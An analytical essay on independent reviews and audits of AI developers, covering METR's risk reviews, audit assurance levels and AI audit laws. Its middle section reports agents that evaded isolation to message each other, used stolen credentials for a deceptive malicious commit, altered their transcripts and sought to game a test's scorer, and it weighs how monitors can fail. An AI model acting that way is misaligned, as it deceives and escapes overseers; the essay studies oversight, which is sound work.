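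A better survey would still collect opinions, and METR had evidence from its own research that such opinions can be far off. The abstract of its 2025 trial appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Afterwards the programmers estimated that the tools had reduced their working time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%.

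The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them at all, even just after using it. Anthropic's employees had a harder question, since they had to predict what Opus 4.6 could do with software that did not exist yet. METR was especially doubtful about participants who had spent little time with the model. The trial does not show that the employees underrated Opus 4.6, since the programmers overrated their tools, which dated from early 2025 and were much weaker than those of 2026.

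### A true conclusion without enough support

METR found gaps in the later steps of the argument too. It thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this. METR did not investigate the point in depth because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons. The danger Anthropic described also does not require full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up greatly. An employee who correctly answered that the model could not replace a researcher might miss this possibility.

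METR agreed with the claims that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether the first claim was sufficient reason to consider the risk low.

METR reached this conclusion using evidence from outside the risk report. It had run its own tests of the model on software tasks, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how employees used the model and scores on a broad index of abilities. METR found this information useful but not enough by itself. METR (2026) wrote that if it had relied only on the original risk report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues as critical.

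Auditors also distinguish a true conclusion from a supported one. Suppose the pump company's engineer estimates that cleaning up the factory site will cost $6.0 million. The auditor finds that the survey omitted a plot of polluted land and that the price per tonne was too high. Three contractors offer to do the whole job for about $6.0 million, so the figure can stay in the accounts. But the auditor has learned not to rely on the engineer's method, because the two errors may not cancel out next year.

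Anthropic is in a similar position with its next model. Much of the outside evidence came from public use after the company released Opus 4.6 in February. A company deciding whether to release a stronger model can't wait for such evidence, and a model that it uses only internally will never produce any. The absence of public reports is also weaker evidence than METR's own tests, and it would mean little if the first people to automate their research kept quiet about it to stay ahead of competitors.

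As in March, METR wrote two versions of the review. In the second, it removed the issues about the missing answer and the word "modest" because it expected Anthropic to correct both. It also raised its rating of the information to sufficient, although Anthropic had not yet published the corrected text. A financial auditor would normally want to see the corrected accounts before giving an opinion. METR promised another review if the published changes affected its opinions, and it recommended the original review to readers.

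### Four companies at once

The March and May reviews each started from a report that Anthropic had written. In a third project, METR wrote the risk assessment itself. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out a plan for regular, comprehensive assessments of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first, which covered the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026. The report, published on May 19, is more than 300 pages long, according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy.

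METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start what METR calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. According to the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.

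METR tested the shared models itself, so it did not have to rely on the developers' scores. It depended more on what the companies reported about how they used and monitored AI internally. It had another source at Anthropic, where a METR researcher had worked for several weeks with access to internal systems, as METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes.

METR's tests of a model, however thorough, cannot show that the company has no stronger one. To check that claim of completeness, a reviewer would need other evidence, such as a list of all saved versions or the records of large training runs. This claim may become more important as developers keep strong models for internal use.

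METR sorted its findings by means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

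METR assessed companies rather than particular models, so it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a release. The assessment also covered models that customers could not yet use. In these respects it resembles a yearly audit of a company more than an inspection of a single product.

### What the companies could remove or stop

A company that gives a reviewer confidential information will want some control over what the reviewer publishes. The terms differed between the reviews:

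| Review | What a company could do | What METR could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report (March) and automated research (May) | Redact sensitive information, or veto the whole review | That a review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| *Frontier Risk Report* (May) | Withdraw silently, or redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Its overall conclusions, without the companies' approval |

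Anthropic made little use of these powers. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of Opus 4.5. In May there were no redactions. METR wrote that in future it wanted companies to be able to redact but not to veto.

METR was free to announce that it was reviewing the report, so if a veto had kept the review from appearing, people could have asked why. Companies had no right to approve the final text of the *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR considered a meaningful improvement. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could have left the project without METR mentioning it.

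Silent withdrawal can mislead readers even if every published finding is accurate. Suppose a reviewer examines ten companies and reaches an unfavourable conclusion about three, but two of those three withdraw. Readers see eight companies, only one with an unfavourable conclusion, so they would estimate the share of unfavourable conclusions at 12.5% instead of 30%. The unpublished versions on Chatbot Arena create the same problem, but here whole companies are missing from the results.

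METR disclosed other compromises. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not note each removal. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting weak claims is good practice, and would bias the report only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard.

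METR explained that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies. It said that no established template existed for this kind of project, and that the companies had given it more non-public information and editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR stood by its conclusions, called the pilot an excellent step forward, and wanted clearer rules in future about what companies must disclose to the reviewer and the public.

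A reader who commented on METR's post called the work important but thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. On this view, the terms show the limits of any voluntary review.

The commenter is largely right about METR's bargaining position. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but METR's *Featured Research* notes that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its work. A company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. Financial auditors also depend on their clients, for fees as well as access, but a public company in the United States must have an audit.

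The published reviews are some evidence against a strong version of the criticism. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic did not use its veto. That took some restraint, though it may have been easier because METR agreed that the risk was very low. But we can't tell from one published unfavourable review how many others a company would have stopped, or how METR might have worded its criticism if it did not need to be invited back.

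Someone other than management could request the review. After the McKesson & Robbins fraud, the SEC recommended that directors who were not company officers nominate the auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could play a similar part. According to thezvi, the Trust had the authority to request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

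### The November 2026 report

METR has since completed another assessment at Anthropic, and this time redactions affected most of the important evidence. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. METR published its conclusions on November 5.

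METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 that Anthropic had recently published in a system card. METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

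Employees using the strongest internal model gave a much larger number. In informal polls and interviews, they reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae describes 12 as the upper limit of their estimates. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. For example, if AI made half the work of a project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would take 54% of its original time, making it only about 1.8 times faster. In May, METR had also doubted a staff survey that suggested the risk was low. Its doubts in November about a poll that pointed the other way suggest that it was applying a consistent standard.

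Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR's statement about this appears in German translation in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a repost on uncutnews.ch, which is otherwise a weak source. According to that translation, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted information. METR also included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

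The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR reported seeing no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment. Because of the redaction, readers can't judge the finding for themselves. The evidence was hard to interpret even for those who saw it, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

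Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a commercial reason to be careful about what it disclosed.

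McCandlish's argument is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify showing them to only one outside group. A second reviewer with the same access could repeat METR's analysis and publish only whether it reached the same result. Competitors would learn almost nothing from that, and the public would no longer depend on a single organisation's judgement.

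## Summer 2026: records selected by the company and analysed by AI

Between its May and November reviews of Anthropic, METR helped investigate an incident at OpenAI and had to find out whether OpenAI had supplied enough records. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

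On July 29, OpenAI agreed that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could investigate seven questions about the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. The investigators could ask for data and question staff, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

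The investigators relied on two kinds of record. Each transcript contains one agent's actions and written reasoning, and the message board contains the agents' messages to each other. Each message should therefore appear both on the board and in the transcript of the agent that posted it. Ordinary test runs lack this kind of double entry, which the investigators used to test whether the transcripts were complete.

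| Visit | Transcripts supplied | Message-board entries supplied | Messages traced to a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Not yet tested |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | The same 1.2 million | Roughly 30% of those about the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in total | The same 1.2 million | 99 of 100 chosen from all messages |

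Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that the agents had split up. Together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

### How OpenAI chose the first transcripts

During the first visit, the investigators knew that OpenAI had selected the transcripts, but not exactly how. They received the full copy of the message board only late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they had spent little time with the larger files and were unsure how complete the data were.

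On August 3 they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of records. They were also willing to continue with the existing ones if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing records, saying it would need substantial additional time to put together everything they had asked for.

On the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had searched for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This is a sensible way to find important transcripts quickly, but it doesn't show how many relevant ones the search missed. An agent that organised other agents' work might never have used any of the search terms. An auditor would have the same difficulty with a list of bad loans that a bank compiled by searching its files for the word "default".

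### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

To measure the gap, the investigators traced messages from the board to the transcripts, as an auditor traces delivery notes to invoices. They picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could find the writers of only 3 of those 15. Because the sample was so small, the true share of attack messages whose writers could be found could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

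OpenAI searched more carefully for the same 15 messages and found 6 of the writers. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, or roughly 30% after allowing for writers that the search had missed. The investigators had warned in their August 7 draft that they might be missing important events. On August 12, OpenAI sent them its result and invited them back to examine a larger set.

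This time OpenAI used a simple rule that the investigators could understand and check. It supplied every test transcript from the two models involved that was dated July 7 to July 13 and contained the message board's address. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

The investigators then drew a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action that posted 93 of them and the probable writer of another 6, leaving one with no known writer. (METR's breakdown adds up to 101, perhaps because one message falls into two categories.) METR concluded that agents in the dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports the slightly weaker claim that the dataset covers at least about 95%, since with one untraced message in 100, the 95% upper confidence bound on the missing share is 4.7%.

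The investigators had transcripts from nearly every agent, but some transcripts stopped early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's computing environment restarted. The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

### What changed and what was still missing

After the second visit, the investigators knew what kinds of messages the agents had sent but were very unsure how sophisticated their cooperation was. The larger dataset showed which agents wrote and read particular messages, so the investigators could follow joint projects over several days. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word in many messages, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. They had thought it referred to a stage of one project.

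They also learned that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so a machine record needs testing too.

The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for a legitimate solution. Earlier accounts gave a different motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigation, describes the aim as stealing the test's solutions.

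The evidence was still incomplete because the agents had also communicated in other places, including outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the same internal software system. METR found this plausible but did not investigate it carefully. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them delete messages. The investigators found no successful deletions and thought them unlikely, but could not rule them out.

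The tracing test is also limited because the sample and the larger set of transcripts both cover only agents that used the board. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without using the board, its transcript would not be in the dataset and its messages could not be in the sample. The pump company's auditor had the same problem when the ledger and the report omitted the same subsidiary.

A reviewer could look for agents that never used the board by starting with Hugging Face's records, which OpenAI did not keep or select. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's own analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The reviewer could trace a random sample of these actions to the transcripts.

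### When AI systems read the evidence

The larger dataset made the investigation more complete, but three people could not read all the data. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read even a one-million-token transcript, which is roughly 750,000 words. At that length, all 1,300 transcripts would take one person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

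The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. The rest were instances of an internal research model, which OpenAI had shut down and blocked even its own researchers from using.

The reading agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or considering whether to alert them. They rated each example and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and some random ones, but had no time to read or use much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches. They admit that they often had to defer to the agents' judgement.

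The investigators found several errors in the agents' work. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and they did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agent in the first tracing test also missed writers, finding only half as many as OpenAI's more careful search.

The reading agents were also too sympathetic to the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The reading agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reading agent, asked to check the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious. This check was little help because the second agent had a similar bias.

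The investigators could not rule out the worse possibility that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied about what it read, since it had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. METR was less sure of its findings here than in simpler incidents that people could investigate by hand, but it considered a comparable investigation without AI completely infeasible in the time available.

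The investigators' best check was on the timing of events. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so an AI-assisted program estimated it from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The investigators hid these known times one by one and compared them with the program's estimates. In about 139,000 trials, half of the errors were under about 12 seconds and 99.8% were under five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours. Known times tended to be close together, so the test was easier than estimating times in the long gaps between them. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and their estimates were correct to within a few minutes.

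A judgement, such as whether an agent was being deceptive, is harder to test. Reviewers could plant transcripts with known misbehaviour and count how many the reading agents find, much as METR had recommended for Anthropic's monitors. They could also have another developer's model read some of the transcripts, or ask people to judge random passages without seeing the AI's verdict. Reading whole transcripts would take much longer, about 2,950 hours for a sample of 59 at 50 hours each.

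Developers face the same problem in their daily monitoring. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so it must read 50 million to 100 million a week. If people read 3,000 random unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, up to 0.1% of the rest could still contain a problem, which is 50,000 to 100,000 transcripts a week. For rare behaviour, planted examples are therefore a more practical test than random samples.

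### How independent was the investigation?

Several readers who commented on the investigators' online summary praised their work but objected to OpenAI's terms. One argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the text, refuse access next time and stop providing free credits. Another thought the team was far too small and its questions far too narrow for such a serious event.

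OpenAI set the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13. According to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to break into its systems after July 13. The investigators could not examine the earlier message board use or the later break-ins. Their agreement also excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

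OpenAI asked for one of the seven questions, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, though it could have been a way to shift blame from the models. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted method, which gives agents a strong reason to look for ways to cheat.

The company could remove any non-public information from the report, as Anthropic could in METR's spring reviews. The company allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. It also removed the description of how they had estimated the length of some gaps in the transcripts, and readers therefore can't check that estimate.

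METR had proposed a higher standard for investigating such incidents on July 28, the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's summary, outside researchers need to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators eventually had nearly complete transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the main model or examine its training data.

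In reply to such concerns, METR again cites its need for good working relationships and says it does not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after an incident. It acknowledges that this influenced its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but stands by its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI was forthcoming and, apart from the redactions marked in the text, removed nothing important to those conclusions.

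The critics are right about the scope, because even good answers to the investigators' seven questions could not tell the public why the models behaved as they did, which may matter most for preventing another attack. Their criticism of the evidence within that scope is less convincing. The investigators reported that the first transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, OpenAI confirmed this, and the investigators then received a much better set. But OpenAI could have refused to invite them back, leaving the public with a report based on 285 transcripts and a warning that most of the evidence was missing.

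### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

In September 2026, Anthropic used AI to produce a figure about itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

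Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company based the index on internal work records, including messages on Slack, its workplace chat system. Anthropic's own models rated the work. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI and the lack of a standard method.

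An auditor watching a company weigh its stock on its own scales would want to test the scales with a known weight. Anthropic's index needs a similar test because Anthropic owns both the records and the rater.

The difference between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, which a written record may not show. If 90% of the work was really at AL3 or above and Claude mistook one in seven AL3 tasks for AL4, a true AL4 share of about 15% would appear as 26%. The low February figure would not rule out this error, because there may have been much less AL3 work to misclassify then. Claude could also mistake AL4 tasks for AL3, which would make the true share higher than 26%.

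A reviewer could test the ratings by having people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's scores. With 300 tasks, the reviewer could estimate the share at AL4 to within about 5 percentage points, if the human ratings were right. The reviewer could also interview the employees who supervised those tasks, and have the same version of Claude rate both the February and August records to check whether a change of rater caused part of the increase.

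These tests would still miss work that left no record. If two researchers settled the direction of a project over lunch, their decision might never appear on Slack, whereas an AI agent normally leaves a log of what it does. The index would then overstate Claude's share. To look for missing human work, a reviewer could take a list of finished projects, ask the people involved how they made the main decisions, and check whether the index included those decisions. The reviewer would also need to know how Anthropic weighted the tasks, since 26% of tasks could be much more or less than 26% of the hours or the important decisions.

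METR's November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the closest thing to an outside test so far. But it covered the speed of Anthropic's progress, not the share of the work that Claude leads, and AI could lead many minor tasks without speeding up progress much.

Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company and have them monitor figures such as this one. It has promised them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They should be able to repeat the ratings with that access if they can choose the sample themselves and see the original work records as well as Claude's summaries.

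## 2025 to 2026: laws and standards for auditing AI developers

METR reviewed OpenAI and Anthropic by invitation and negotiated the terms of the reviews with each company. Lawmakers have begun to require outside audits of AI developers. In Illinois, large developers will need one every year from 2028. In September 2026, six companies also promised the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But a developer could meet these obligations with an audit that accepts its run log without testing it, unless the law or a professional standard specifies how the auditor must test the log.

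### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and other researchers proposed a framework for these audits. In an audit of a frontier AI developer, as they define it, a third party checks whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep access to nonpublic information for both. The framework covers developers whose models are at most about a year behind the best, and it applies to the whole company, including models that only its own staff use.

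Audits can differ greatly in depth, so the researchers defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor checks more and takes less on trust:

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning, some internal information and the company's written statements | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
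| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing power, internal safety documents and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their inner workings, detailed logs, training data, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring systems work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
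| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, and inspections of buildings and hardware at short notice | Very little, mainly that nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 examining the developer that reported 1,840 of its 2,000 simulated network attacks would run separate tests. The auditor might notice that the model succeeded more often than the report claimed, but would have no way to find the 160 missing runs.

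At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, samples its logs and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. The researchers expect this to reveal results that the developer picked because they looked good. This is likely if the auditor draws the sample from the full log and looks for each sampled run in the report, but much less likely if the developer chooses the sample or has also deleted the 160 runs from the log.

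An auditor at AAL-3 should find most deliberate concealment. However, one of the main tools at this level is compute accounting, or tracking what the company's computers were used for. The researchers expect it to reveal large training runs, but the missing attacks would use far less computing power. Only AAL-4 aims to detect even fairly small hidden jobs.

The researchers name completeness as one of three technical obstacles to the higher levels. Besides compute accounting, they suggest sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and rewarding employees who report omissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the researchers want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as a financial auditor might.

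### Which levels are feasible

The researchers thought auditors could already work at AAL-1, and could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought that with enough investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were very unsure of both dates.

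METR's 2025 review of GPT-5 seems closest to AAL-1, because it lasted three weeks and relied on OpenAI's written answers. The *Frontier Risk Report* had some features of AAL-2, including access to internal models at four companies and details of how they monitored AI. These classifications are inferred from the published descriptions of the levels.

The researchers concede that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other professions' rules. They include it because it is better evidence than a developer's assessment of itself. Including it is reasonable as long as the auditor states the level prominently, because a reader who sees only the word "audit" may assume that somebody checked the logs.

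### Cost, confidentiality and the supply of auditors

The fees are small for the largest companies. For a developer above the Illinois law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of revenue. But the researchers call their estimates very uncertain, and the work can easily cost more. OpenAI's free credits for the August investigation alone were worth more than the lower estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

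The researchers suggest matching the audit level to the risk and automating some of the work to address concerns about cost. They admit that auditors might spend the savings on more computing power for harder tests. They also want a wide range of companies to take part, since otherwise careless developers could save money by skipping the audits that careful ones pay for.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. An auditor with full access could leak a model or the methods used to train it, and one who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. The researchers suggest checking auditors' backgrounds, having them work on company premises, and dividing secrets among several auditors. They also want secure computing environments that let the auditor test a model without letting the auditor copy it or the company see the auditor's questions. OpenMined, which develops privacy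 software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that customers do not use.

Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. For example, the developer in the network test could seal its log with a digital fingerprint and prove that the sealed log contains 1,840 runs and 46 successes. Competitors would learn nothing else. But the proof would show only that the developer counted correctly, not that the log was complete when the developer sealed it.

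The third objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. An audit may need experts in AI testing, computer security and biological weapons, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they would examine. The researchers would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the audited developer and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor, and training and accreditation could bring in academics.

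Illinois lawmakers discussed the same problem. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Didech, a sponsor of the bill, who was comfortable with the audit requirement because both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. The lawmakers also postponed the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028.

Didech may be right about the number of firms, but accounting firms and specialist AI firms have different skills. An accounting firm knows how to test whether a list is complete, but may not recognise a badly designed test of hacking ability. A specialist AI firm may have the opposite weakness. They would probably need to work together, with one lead auditor responsible for the result.

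The PCAOB's inspections show that even qualified auditors can do poor work, so the researchers recommend a similar body for AI, with the power to inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want to move away from the usual arrangement in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

### Existing standards for other kinds of information

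Auditors of AI developers could start from the IAASB's existing standards for checking information outside a company's financial statements. ISAE 3000 can apply to many subjects. ISSA 5000, which the board issued in November 2024, covers sustainability reports on topics such as carbon emissions and workplace accidents. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

Both standards allow two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still be meaningful. The practitioner then gives a negatively worded conclusion that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material misstatement.

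For the network test, a practitioner who gave reasonable assurance would state an opinion that the 2.5% success rate was correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, the practitioner would state only that they had found no reason to believe it was wrong. Someone who had done little to look for missing runs could more easily make the limited-assurance statement.

For both limited and reasonable assurance, ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to consider whether information used as evidence is relevant and reliable. If the practitioner doubts its reliability, or if two sources disagree, they must decide what further work to do. The two levels differ more in how they treat the company's controls. For limited assurance, the practitioner must consider the process the company used to prepare the information. For reasonable assurance, they must also evaluate the design of the relevant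 controls and check whether those controls exist by doing more than asking staff.

ISSA 5000 requires the practitioner to evaluate the relevance and reliability of such information, whether it comes from inside or outside the company. This is somewhat more demanding than having to "consider" them. Neither standard lists tests for AI run logs, but a practitioner who followed either one would have to think about where a log came from before accepting it.

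A practitioner could use ISAE 3000 for an evaluation report today if the developer and the practitioner had suitable criteria to judge it against. A report that omits 160 runs could pass if the criteria only require it to describe the developer's tests, but the practitioner has to look for missing runs if the criteria require the report to include every run of the stated test on the stated model.

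### Europe, California and New York

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, commits developers to doing their own tests and having independent outside evaluators test the models too. Developers are exempt from the outside testing if, for example, a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they search for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

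Under the code, developers also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more. These samples let officials see what a test was like, but five are too few to judge a whole evaluation. Even if all five were free of errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 45%. Officials also can't use the samples to find runs missing from the developer's records. The code gives outside evaluators a role in testing the model, but it does not specify how anyone must test the developer's own results.

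California's first major law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither state requires independent audits. Neither law therefore has a rule on how an auditor must test a developer's information.

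Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California laws in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 creates a process for designating "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813, which he wrote, as a voluntary framework. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must organise working groups to identify standards and develop procedures for the new organisations. This work could lead to rules on testing company-produced information, but the law leaves the methods to be decided later.

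Under an early version of SB 813, if a model certified by an approved organisation harmed someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Lawmakers removed this provision. Brundage and the other researchers warn that giving developers broad legal protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. The risk would be especially high if the auditor did not have to check whether the developer's test results were complete.

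CalMatters reports that AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to meet standards of independence and give the developer a signed, dated statement that the audit followed the law. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", a phrase that offers little guidance for a new profession. It also applied only to audits required by state law, and SB 53 does not require any.

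### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) was the only AI law in the United States that required third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). The requirement applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

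The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act does not define these terms. American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which require auditors to evaluate the information they use as evidence. An auditor could reasonably argue that this requirement covers run logs, though a developer could reply that those standards are for financial statements. The Act may therefore require auditors to evaluate information the developer produces, but it does not clearly say so.

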